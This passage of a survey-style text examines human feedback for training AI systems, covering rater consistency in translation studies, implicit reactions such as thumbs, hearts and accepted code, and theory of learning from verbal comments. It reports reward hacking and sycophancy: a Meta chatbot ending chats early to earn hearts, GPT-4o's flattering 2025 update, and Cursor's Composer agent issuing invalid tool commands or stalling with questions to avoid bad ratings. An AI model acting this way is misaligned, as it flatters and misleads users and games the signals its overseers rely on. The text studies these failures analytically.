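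Much of the disagreement between raters came from individual people rating inconsistently. For standardised ratings, disagreement was 72% of the chance level between different people and 60% when one person rated the same translation twice. By the reasoning in Saravanan and colleagues' formula, lasting differences between people account for about a sixth of the disagreement between raters. For comparisons, the figures are 76% and 49%, so lasting differences account for roughly a third.

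The last two rows of the table show how much agreement improves when researchers discard data. The gain from dropping disputed items is less impressive than the other, because removing them raises agreement almost by definition.

Participants found comparing slightly easier than rating. Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other and judging long sentences with a few serious mistakes. People who compared translations had trouble when the two were similar or equally bad.

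### Training a translation system on the feedback

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the averaged, standardised ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. Because 800 translations are very few, they added 90,000 more that a program had scored against reference translations. They used each reward model to train a general-purpose translation system for TED talks. For comparison, they repeated the training with simulated feedback computed from references. The table gives the results in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale.

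| Feedback used in training | From people | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Scores for the 800 translations, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model from comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model from ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Unlimited scores for new translations | – | 32.5 |

Most of the gap between 28.1 and 32.5 comes from the amount of feedback rather than its source. Replacing people's ratings with simulated scores for the same translations raised the result by only 0.1. In the last row, the system received an accurate score for every new translation it tried. The simulated scores also measured almost the same thing as BLEU, whereas the students never saw the references and could reward a good translation that used different words.

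Averaging also hid much of the raters' inconsistency. The formula above gives a reliability of about 0.86 for an average of 16 standardised ratings with an alpha of 0.28, but a deployed system usually gets at most one rating of each translation.

### Adding human-like noise to simulated ratings

A simulated rater normally gives exact, consistent scores and uses the whole scale. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, made simulated ratings imperfect. Their system translated about 165,000 sentences each from German and Chinese into English and received one score per translation. With exact scores, average sentence-level BLEU rose by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese.

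Rounding the scores did no harm as long as at least six levels remained, and the system still improved by at least a point when scores were rounded to 0 or 1. To imitate harsh or generous raters, the researchers replaced each score s, between 0 and 1, with s^ρ. The system kept at least 90% of its gain in most of these tests. With the harshest raters (ρ = 4), for whom a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, the gain for Chinese fell by 35%.

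Random variation in the ratings reduced the gain the most. Nguyen and colleagues modeled this variation on crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations. On a 100-point scale, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 33 points for a translation with an average rating of 50, but only about 7 for one with an average of 90. Adding this much noise cut the gain by about 30%, while adding noise with a fifth of that variance had no clear effect.

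Nguyen and colleagues call their method robust, which is fair for coarse and skewed scales but too strong for a loss of 30%. The result shows that a system can learn from single, inconsistent ratings if it gets enough of them. However, better translations still get higher scores on average under all these distortions. The simulation didn't include a consistent bias, such as a preference for literal translations. The noise also depended only on a translation's score, although some sentences are harder to judge than others.

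### Why ratings beat comparisons

Ji and colleagues found an advantage for comparisons only when they assumed that comparisons were free of the bias in ratings, which may explain why the 2018 results seem to contradict the theory. The students who compared translations agreed with each other no more than those who rated them, so there is little sign that their judgements were more reliable. Standardising the ratings also removed some of the raters' bias before training.

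Comparisons have to be less noisy than ratings to be equally useful, because each one gives less information. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues found that comparisons were less noisy and typically faster in various tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but gave smaller errors only when the noise was low enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, with enough data spread evenly over the items, the better format depends on the noise levels and the range of true values, not on the number of judgements.

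Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the better training results from ratings to their reliability. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also gave better results than comparisons (28.2 versus 27.8) when the feedback was simulated rather than collected from people.

The training method may have put comparisons at a disadvantage. Comparing two translations of one sentence determines their rewards only up to a constant, which can differ between sentences. But Kreutzer and colleagues tested their reward models by ranking 1,314 new translations together. The models' rewards correlated with the number of corrections each translation needed, with a strength of 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. During training, they subtracted a running average from the rewards, which doesn't remove a different constant for each sentence. Subtracting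 a separate baseline for each sentence would have tested comparisons more fairly.

### Later tests of the two formats

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with professional translators. The same three people judged each translation in three ways. Song and colleagues converted every result into "first better", "tie" or "second better" before calculating alpha, which makes the formats easier to compare than in the 2018 study.

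| | One translation, marking errors | Two translations, marking errors | Two translations, choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Simply choosing the better translation again hardly improved agreement. Agreement improved most when translators saw both translations and also marked the errors. Their consistency in marking errors that both translations shared rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese and from 45% to 79% for German. Agreement was low overall partly because Song and colleagues chose pairs of systems of similar quality.

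Comparisons have been somewhat more consistent than ratings in studies of images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the aesthetic quality of images. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons more consistent, but it had only eight participants.

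### Consistency on language-model answers

People who compare language-model answers have agreed more than the translation raters did, although the tasks differ. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.47, after the researchers excluded a sixth who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other had a preference. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.59 for three raters who made 400 comparisons of dialogues about dementia care.

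*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found far higher agreement. Nine annotators rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. One possible reason is that the responses differed obviously in quality, since almost everyone can tell a correct answer from nonsense.

People are less consistent when they have only a slight preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If all pairs were equally hard and nobody remembered their earlier choice, 68% would mean people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

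Average preferences can be stable even when individual judgements are unreliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, split its judgements into random halves and compared the average preferences. Reliability was 0.975 when judges saw an advertising label and 0.966 when they didn't. A developer can therefore learn accurately which kind of advertisement people prefer overall.

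The way annotators read may help identify unreliable labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who reread the text agreed more often, while those who went back and forth between two answers at least twice agreed less often.

None of these studies had people both rate and compare the same language-model answers, so they can't show whether the 2018 result for the two formats holds for chatbots. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) compares the formats, but mainly with language models as judges. In that study, a feature such as an assertive tone could decide a comparison between two answers that got identical scores when scored separately.

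### Telling judges more about the user

Judges may disagree because they imagine different users. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding invented details to vague questions. For "Is coffee good for you?", a judge might learn that the user has high blood pressure. Three people judged each pair of answers. Agreement was the share of individual judgements that matched the majority, so a 2–1 split counted as 67%.

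When judges received these details about the user but the models answered without them, agreement rose for three pairs of models, from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71%, and from 71% to 74%, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models also received the details before answering, agreement rose significantly for one pair, by about 9 points. Judges who had the details also relied less on style when explaining their choices.

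The information could change which model won. Without it, people preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the judges had it, people preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Giving it only to the judges didn't reverse people's preference, so the change in the answers mattered too.

### When inconsistency is more than noise

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly identical chatbot exchanges. In PRISM, a dataset with ratings on a 100-point scale, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They examined 44 of these cases with identical text and judged that 25 gave the rater no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, the rater could reasonably have judged the answer in different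 ways. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model could seem balanced or evasive.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. Collecting more ratings would therefore not necessarily correct it. The scale may explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, keeping only consistent annotators would favour strict ones without necessarily making the verdicts more accurate.

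Repeated questions also can't show whether annotators are judging the same thing. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would be perfectly consistent, but training a reward model on both sets of labels assumes they measure the same quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and testing whether different groups respond to the same items differently.

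## Observation of deployed systems: stars, clicks and thumbs

The annotators in these studies judged every answer on their list, but users of a deployed system rate an answer only if they choose to. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 70% of them are satisfied with its answer. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the operator gets 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Only 32% of the ratings are positive, although most users were satisfied.

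An operator who knew these response rates could divide 14 by 0.02 and 30 by 0.1 to recover the 700 satisfied and 300 dissatisfied users. Propensity weighting uses the same arithmetic, but it divides by the probability that the system chose an answer, which the system can record. Nobody records how likely a satisfied user was to react. Without the response rates, the operator couldn't rule out that only 32% of users were satisfied and 4.4% of each group responded, which would produce the same 14 and 30 presses.

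Comparing two versions of the chatbot is safer, as long as the response rates stay the same. If a new version satisfies 80% of users, the operator gets 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The positive share, 44%, is still far below the true 80%, but it has risen along with satisfaction. If instead the new version satisfies no more people than the old one, but its warm tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to react, the operator gets 28 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. That is 48% positive, so this version looks better than the one that satisfied more users.

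Some reactions have no negative form. A user may copy a good answer, but not copying it doesn't show that the user disliked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two factors, whether the user liked the answer and whether they acted on it. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, even one they enjoyed.

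Their method trains one model to predict whether a user likes an answer and another to predict whether a user who likes it will act, and uses both to estimate whether a user who didn't act liked the answer. If each model gives a probability of 50%, for example, there is a one-in-three chance that the user liked an answer they didn't copy. Wang and colleagues prove that the method learns from the right objective on average if these estimates are correct. However, a copy rate of 10% could mean that half of users like an answer and a fifth of those copy it, or that a fifth like it and half of those copy it. Telling these cases apart requires information other than the copies. In the experiments, a program selected which known ratings to hide, so the results don't show how well the method would interpret real users' silence.

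### Stars and searches on eBay

Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first real-world test of whether user feedback could improve neural machine translation. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let users rate each translation from one to five stars, without explaining what the stars meant. The researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

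Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the same translations. The correlation between their average ratings and the users' was −0.05, practically zero. For example, users gave one star to the translated title for a mix of bush beans, which the experts rated 4.66 on average. The experts also hardly agreed with each other, so even careful users could not have matched them closely. Three other experts had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with a user's rating. They accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, mostly the high ones.

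Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation system on these ratings, using methods designed for logs in which the old system always gave the same output for a given input. They also tried ignoring the ratings and treating the old system's translations as correct. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Training | Star data | Search data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Stars as rewards | 28.19 or 28.41, depending on the method | – |
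| Stars as rewards, randomly shuffled | 28.19 | – |
| All logged translations, treated as correct | 34.47 | 34.39 |
| A random selection of them | 34.16 | 34.13 |
| Only those with five stars, or with every word of the user's query | 34.35 | 34.17 |
| Matches with the query as rewards for single words | – | 34.52 |

Using the stars as rewards gave no gain, and shuffled stars did as well as real ones. Copying the old system's translations raised the score by about 6 points, but choosing only five-star translations was not significantly better than choosing at random. The new system had never seen product titles before, so it seems to have benefited from seeing the titles rather than from users' ratings of the translations.

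The search data came from people who typed queries in Spanish on eBay. The site translated each query into English, searched for products, and showed their titles in Spanish. When a user clicked on a title, the log stored it with the query. Filtering out cases where the query or the search had probably gone wrong left 164,065 examples.

Every example included a click, so clicks couldn't separate good translations from bad ones. The query was more useful because it showed which words the user expected. Someone who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) got a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura". The query suggests that "candado" would have been better, although the system never showed a title with that word. The query also identifies which word was wrong, whereas a low star rating applies to the whole title.

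Rewarding these matches word by word gave the highest BLEU score, but it was only 0.13 above the score from copying all the translations. The gain was clearer in the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles, which rose from 63.2% to 68.1%. This measure was the easiest to improve because it is close to what the training rewarded. Kreutzer and colleagues had to combine the reward with ordinary training because the system would otherwise have learned to produce only the query.

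### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Star ratings on eBay were too unreliable to teach the system anything. Reactions to chatbots can be much more predictable, but predictable reactions aren't necessarily good rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether an answer from Meta's chatbot would get a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users give to about one message in 1,000. They counted every answer without a heart as a 0, including those that users liked without saying so.

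The model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Han and colleagues then trained new versions on a mix of the model's reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety. They assigned users at random to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

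| Weight of the heart reward | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the highest weight also said goodbye to people who had not finished talking, and it kept replying with farewells when one user typed gibberish.

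People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one in the training data. The reward model learned this correlation correctly, but a farewell doesn't make a conversation good. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

### Why predicted thumbs made poor rewards

Another team at Meta reached a more negative conclusion about using such reactions as rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from a preference model fitted to comparisons by trained annotators. The team also trained models to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

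In a small study, these two predictions closely tracked the preference model's scores, and all of them rose from version 7 to version 12. Nie and colleagues still found the predictions unsuitable for direct optimisation, because a chatbot could exploit four biases in them.

**Delayed reactions.** Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the prediction model favoured long answers over questions. Delayed feedback violates the bandit assumption that the reaction to an action reflects everything the action achieved. Unlike the dog trainers, chatbot users often don't praise steps whose benefit comes later, so a chatbot that maximises immediate reactions learns to guess instead of asking.

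**Praise at the end of a chat.** Users tended to press thumbs-up on the last message, which often contained thanks or good wishes, so a polite farewell received approval that they meant for the whole conversation. This breaks the assumptions that errors cancel out and that whether users respond doesn't depend on their opinion. The learner can get more thumbs-up by flattering users or saying goodbye early, as in the experiment with hearts.

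**Approval rates that differ by task.** The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down was much higher for some tasks than for others, so a rating didn't mean the same thing in every task. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 60% in image generation, with equal numbers of ratings for each. Given a random pair of one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, a model that only recognises the task can pick out the thumbs-up 70% of the time, if it guesses when the tasks are the same. This model can't help choose between two answers to the same prompt, even though its score makes it look like a fairly good predictor.

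**Earlier turns that affect the rating.** The prediction models gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed before the last answer, and too little to the answer itself. The conversation was part of the context, so the bandit assumption about earlier events still held in principle. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a mediocre fifth answer after four good ones, the first four may be enough to predict the thumbs-up. But the learner has to estimate whether a different fifth answer would have pleased the user more.

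These biases explain how predicted thumbs could track the preference model and still be poor rewards. An average over thousands of prompts can show that one version is better than another even if the predictions for individual answers are rough. But training favours the individual answers whose predicted ratings are too high.

The preference model had a related weakness. When Nie and colleagues searched for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because long conversations scored lower regardless of answer quality. This is the problem of the undetermined constant, and they avoided it by instead choosing the prompts where scores varied most across several answers.

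Version 12 showed that even the preference model could mislead the team if they trained too hard on it. Reward models scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a week-long randomised test, the share of users who were active hardly changed (+0.05%), and active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

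Nie and colleagues cite this failure and the four biases as their reason for using predicted thumbs only to help select training examples. They give no engagement figures for a version trained directly on predicted thumbs, so their case against it rests mainly on the biases they observed. They also measured success by how much people used the product, which isn't the same as how much it helped them.

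### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

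A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the existing rewards. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

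This account doesn't show that thumbs caused the problem on their own. The same update changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results for a version with the other changes but without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much that reward contributed.

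Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on these ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a test that counts the ratings then shows an improvement. Assigning users at random doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the measure itself.

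Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the user results were positive. It later said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when such results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, although that feedback takes longer to arrive.

### Learning from accepted and rejected code

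Training on live reactions has worked better in programming tools. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns

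0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average. The model should therefore show a suggestion only if p is above 25%. It doesn't have to estimate p separately, because training adjusts the probabilities of its choices directly, as REINFORCE does.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Jackson and colleagues don't describe a randomised comparison, so some of the change could have other causes.

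This task fits the bandit model unusually well. Programmers either accept a suggestion or don't, so Cursor gets a result for every suggestion it shows, not just the ones people rate. Each decision comes within moments and concerns a single suggestion. The model also varies its choices, and Cursor collects new data every two hours or so, which keeps the data close to the current model's behaviour. However, accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that the code is correct.

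Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company could release a new version every five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so users may have complained less partly because they waited less.

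Composer also learned to avoid bad ratings. Its training data at first left out attempts in which the agent gave an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Those attempts never earned a negative reward, so the agent learned to give invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. As in the earlier example where disapproval counted as −1, the agent did better with no record than with a bad one. Counting invalid commands as failures solved the problem.

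The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since the reward penalised bad code but not code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the team changed the reward. At Meta, the thumbs discouraged questions instead. In both cases, the immediate reward for a question didn't reflect how much the question would help the user later.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users have work to finish. That is plausible for code, which people can run and test, but less so for flattering advice, which they may keep approving for a long time.

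### What logs show about cause

Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random, so their training very probably caused the increase in hearts. The evidence for the 9.7% increase is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because they treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

Without random assignment, the cause is much less clear. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. They adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But people who like a product may both give hearts and come back, so persuading them to give more hearts wouldn't necessarily make them stay.

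Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting what to say to a partner. Flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways they often regretted.

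The higher approval might mean that people like being told what to think, or that people who seek validation give generous ratings whatever the answer. Sharma and colleagues point out that the ratings apply to whole conversations, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Propensity weighting can't estimate those missing ratings in practice, because a chatbot hardly ever writes the same long answer twice.

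They also used 360 prompts written to invite this kind of distortion to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest, out of up to 32, didn't change the rate of such answers much. The preference in the raw thumbs ratings therefore didn't carry over strongly to this reward model, but the model didn't correct the behaviour either.

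The flagged share of rated conversations rose during 2025, but this could partly reflect a change in who was rating. Suppose 90 of every 100 ratings concern simple mistakes and 10 concern personal advice. If a better model makes half as many mistakes, there are 45 ratings about mistakes and still 10 about personal advice. The share about personal advice rises from 10% to 18%, although those conversations haven't changed.

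Operators can check some of this directly. Shuffling the ratings, as in the eBay study, shows whether training uses any information in them. To measure the bias from who responds, an operator could ask a random sample of users for ratings and compare these with the ratings people volunteer. In the example at the start of this section, if everyone sampled replied, about 70% would say they were satisfied, compared with 32% of those who pressed a button unasked. Some people would ignore the request, so the comparison would measure only part of the bias.

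## Theory and model experiments: feedback that states its reason

Operators could not tell from hearts and thumbs why people liked an answer. Users can also give their reasons, and a lock with a four-digit code shows how much this can help. If the lock's owner tells a learner only whether each guess is right, the learner may need 10,000 guesses, and about 5,000 on average. If the owner says which digits are right, the learner can start with 0000, keep every correct digit, and raise the others by one each time. This takes at most 10 guesses, because each position has only ten possible digits.

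The two comments differ in how much they rule out. "Wrong" eliminates one code, while "the third digit is wrong" eliminates 1,000, nearly all of which the learner has never tried. Other comments fall in between or do even better:

| What the owner says after a wrong guess | Most guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Only that it was wrong | 10,000 |
| The position of the first wrong digit | 37 |
| Which digits are right | 10 |
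| The first wrong digit and its correct value | 5 |
| The whole code | 2 |

The figure of 37 allows for nine wrong digits at each of the four positions, followed by the correct code.

Real comments are rarely this useful. The example assumes that the owner is always truthful and can judge each digit separately, and that the learner understands every word. A user who says an answer about rice "felt off" rules out very little.

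### A hidden reward and a set of hypotheses

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general model. In each round, the learner takes an action and receives a comment. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1 that the learner never sees, and regret is measured in this reward.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses. Each is a description detailed enough to determine both the reward of every action and the comments it would attract, such as an account of which films a user enjoys. The theory makes three assumptions:

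- One hypothesis is true, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis how good each action would be.
- The learner can check a comment against a hypothesis. A loss ℓ(a, o, η) is 0 if comment o on action a is consistent with hypothesis η, and up to 1 if it isn't.
- On average, the true hypothesis has a loss at least as low as any other.

Suppose the learner guesses 4123 and the owner says that only the first and third digits are right. The code 4729 is consistent with this, so its loss is 0. If the code were 4792, only the first digit would be right, so the comment would be wrong about one of the four positions and the loss would be 1/4. Only 81 of the 10,000 codes have a loss of 0.

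In interaction-grounded learning, the learner had to discover what each signal meant and could get the meanings backwards. Here the learner understands the language from the start, but it doesn't need a model of how people choose their words.

The ordinary bandit is a special case in which the comment is just the reward, written as a number. Each hypothesis is then a possible reward function, and the loss can be (o − r_η(a))². Comparisons and demonstrations of the right action also fit the model.

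### Measuring what comments reveal

The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard it is to learn about rewards from comments. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which every action could still surprise a learner that knows the comments on the earlier ones. An action a could surprise the learner if there are two hypotheses, η and η′, such that

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε², but |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε.

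The sum runs over the earlier actions, the comments O are those that people would make if η′ were true, and ℓ_min is the lowest average loss of any hypothesis. In other words, η fits the comments almost as well as possible even if η′ is true, but the two disagree about the reward of the next action. (The full definition also allows values larger than ε, as long as the whole list uses the same one.)

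Xu and colleagues consider a solution with L steps and n options at each step. They show that the dimension grows no faster than nᴸ if the comment indicates only whether the whole solution is right. This bound falls to nL if the comment identifies the first mistake, and to L if it also corrects that mistake. If the comment gives the whole solution, the dimension is constant.

They also prove that, by this measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments distinguish between hypotheses at least as well as rewards would. Comparisons don't always meet this condition, because they leave a constant in the reward undetermined. Random text reveals nothing, so its dimension is infinite.

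The dimension can also be infinite when the problem is easy. If a user dictates the ideal answer, the learner can repeat it without knowing how good the other answers are. The dimension is therefore not a lower limit on how long learning takes.

### An algorithm that eliminates hypotheses

Their algorithm, HELiX, repeats three steps:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average loss so far is close to the lowest.
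2. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under that hypothesis.

The second step stops the learner from exploring after a user has dictated the answer. Regret grows roughly as

T^(3/4) (log N)^(1/4) √d,

where N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and d is the transfer eluder dimension. The growth in T is slower, √T, when the comment determines the reward and the loss is squared error, as in an ordinary bandit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the general bound promises something better than losing every round only after about d² rounds. That is 1,600 rounds if d is 40, as when the owner points out the first wrong digit, and 16 if d is 4, as when the owner also corrects it.

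Xu and colleagues tested a practical version with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two games. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships and received feedback after each shot on whether it had hit a ship. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. At each turn, the model proposed three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. This method earned more reward than asking the model for one line of reasoning and one action, especially in Minesweeper, but used about four times as many tokens.

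The test shows that considering several hypotheses helps. We can't conclude from it that comments help, because both methods received the same feedback. The feedback also came from the game program, so it was always true. In ten Battleship games the researchers checked by hand, the true hypothesis was among the model's candidates in 96% of steps. A user's vague complaint would be harder to interpret than this feedback.

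*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) uses a narrower model, in which comments may reveal requirements that an action violated. For the rice answer, "too long" and "wrong number of days" would be such comments. The learner searches for a region of actions that meet every requirement. Once it finds one, any remaining loss depends only on how much quality varies within that region.

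### Why a reason is different from more context

To add context to their model, Xu and colleagues treat each context-action pair as a separate action and let the learner choose only among pairs that match the current context. The regret analysis still applies to this version. Unlike context, which can change which action is best from one round to the next, a comment changes only what the learner knows about the actions.

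Suppose the learner now faces one of two doors at random, each with its own code. The table shows what happens when the learner can see which door it is facing and when it can't.

| | Owner says only right or wrong | Owner says which digits are right |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner sees which door it is** | Up to 10,000 guesses per door, then always succeeds | Up to 10 guesses per door, then always succeeds |
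| **Learner can't see which door it is** | Learns slowly, then succeeds half the time | Learns faster, then succeeds half the time |

Seeing the door raises the best possible success rate from 50% to 100%, but doesn't make either code easier to find. Comments on the digits help with finding the codes, but if the door is hidden, the best possible success rate stays at 50% because no single guess can open both doors.

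In practice, one remark can be both feedback and context. If a student rejects a list of colleges by saying "I can't afford any of these", the chatbot learns what was wrong with the list and gets context for that student's next question.

### Training on comments without scoring them

Developers usually convert comments into scores before training, which loses information. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both receive a score of 0.8. They instead train a model to reproduce each answer given the prompt and the comment it received. After training, a user asks for an answer that would earn a particular comment, such as "correct and clear".

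With enough data, the trained policy is

π(a|x, c) ∝ π₀(a|x) × P(c|x, a),

where c is the requested comment and π₀ is the original model. Suppose the original model writes long answers 80% of the time and short ones 20%. Reviewers call 10% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones "concise". The weights are then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so a request for a "concise" answer produces a short one 60% of the time.

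This approach still has an implied reward. Luo and colleagues show that the same policy is optimal for the penalised objective used in RLHF if the reward is log P(c|x, a) and the penalty weight λ is 1. The advantage is that the user can choose the comment, and so the implied reward, after training.

In a second stage, the model writes answers while aiming for positive comments, then trains on the comments those answers actually receive. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with comments from GPT-5-nano. The main comparisons were with training only on correct answers and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the scores of several answers to the same question. GRPO used scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its comments. The table shows average accuracy.

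| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The results suggest that training on comments can match training on scores. The leads of 0.3 points over the best alternative are too small to show that training on comments is better.

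The model learned what the comments meant. On 500 mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% right when asked for one that a reviewer would call incoherent. But comments about length made the second stage unstable. When the requested comments included praise for conciseness, answers got shorter and shorter, so the researchers removed those comments.

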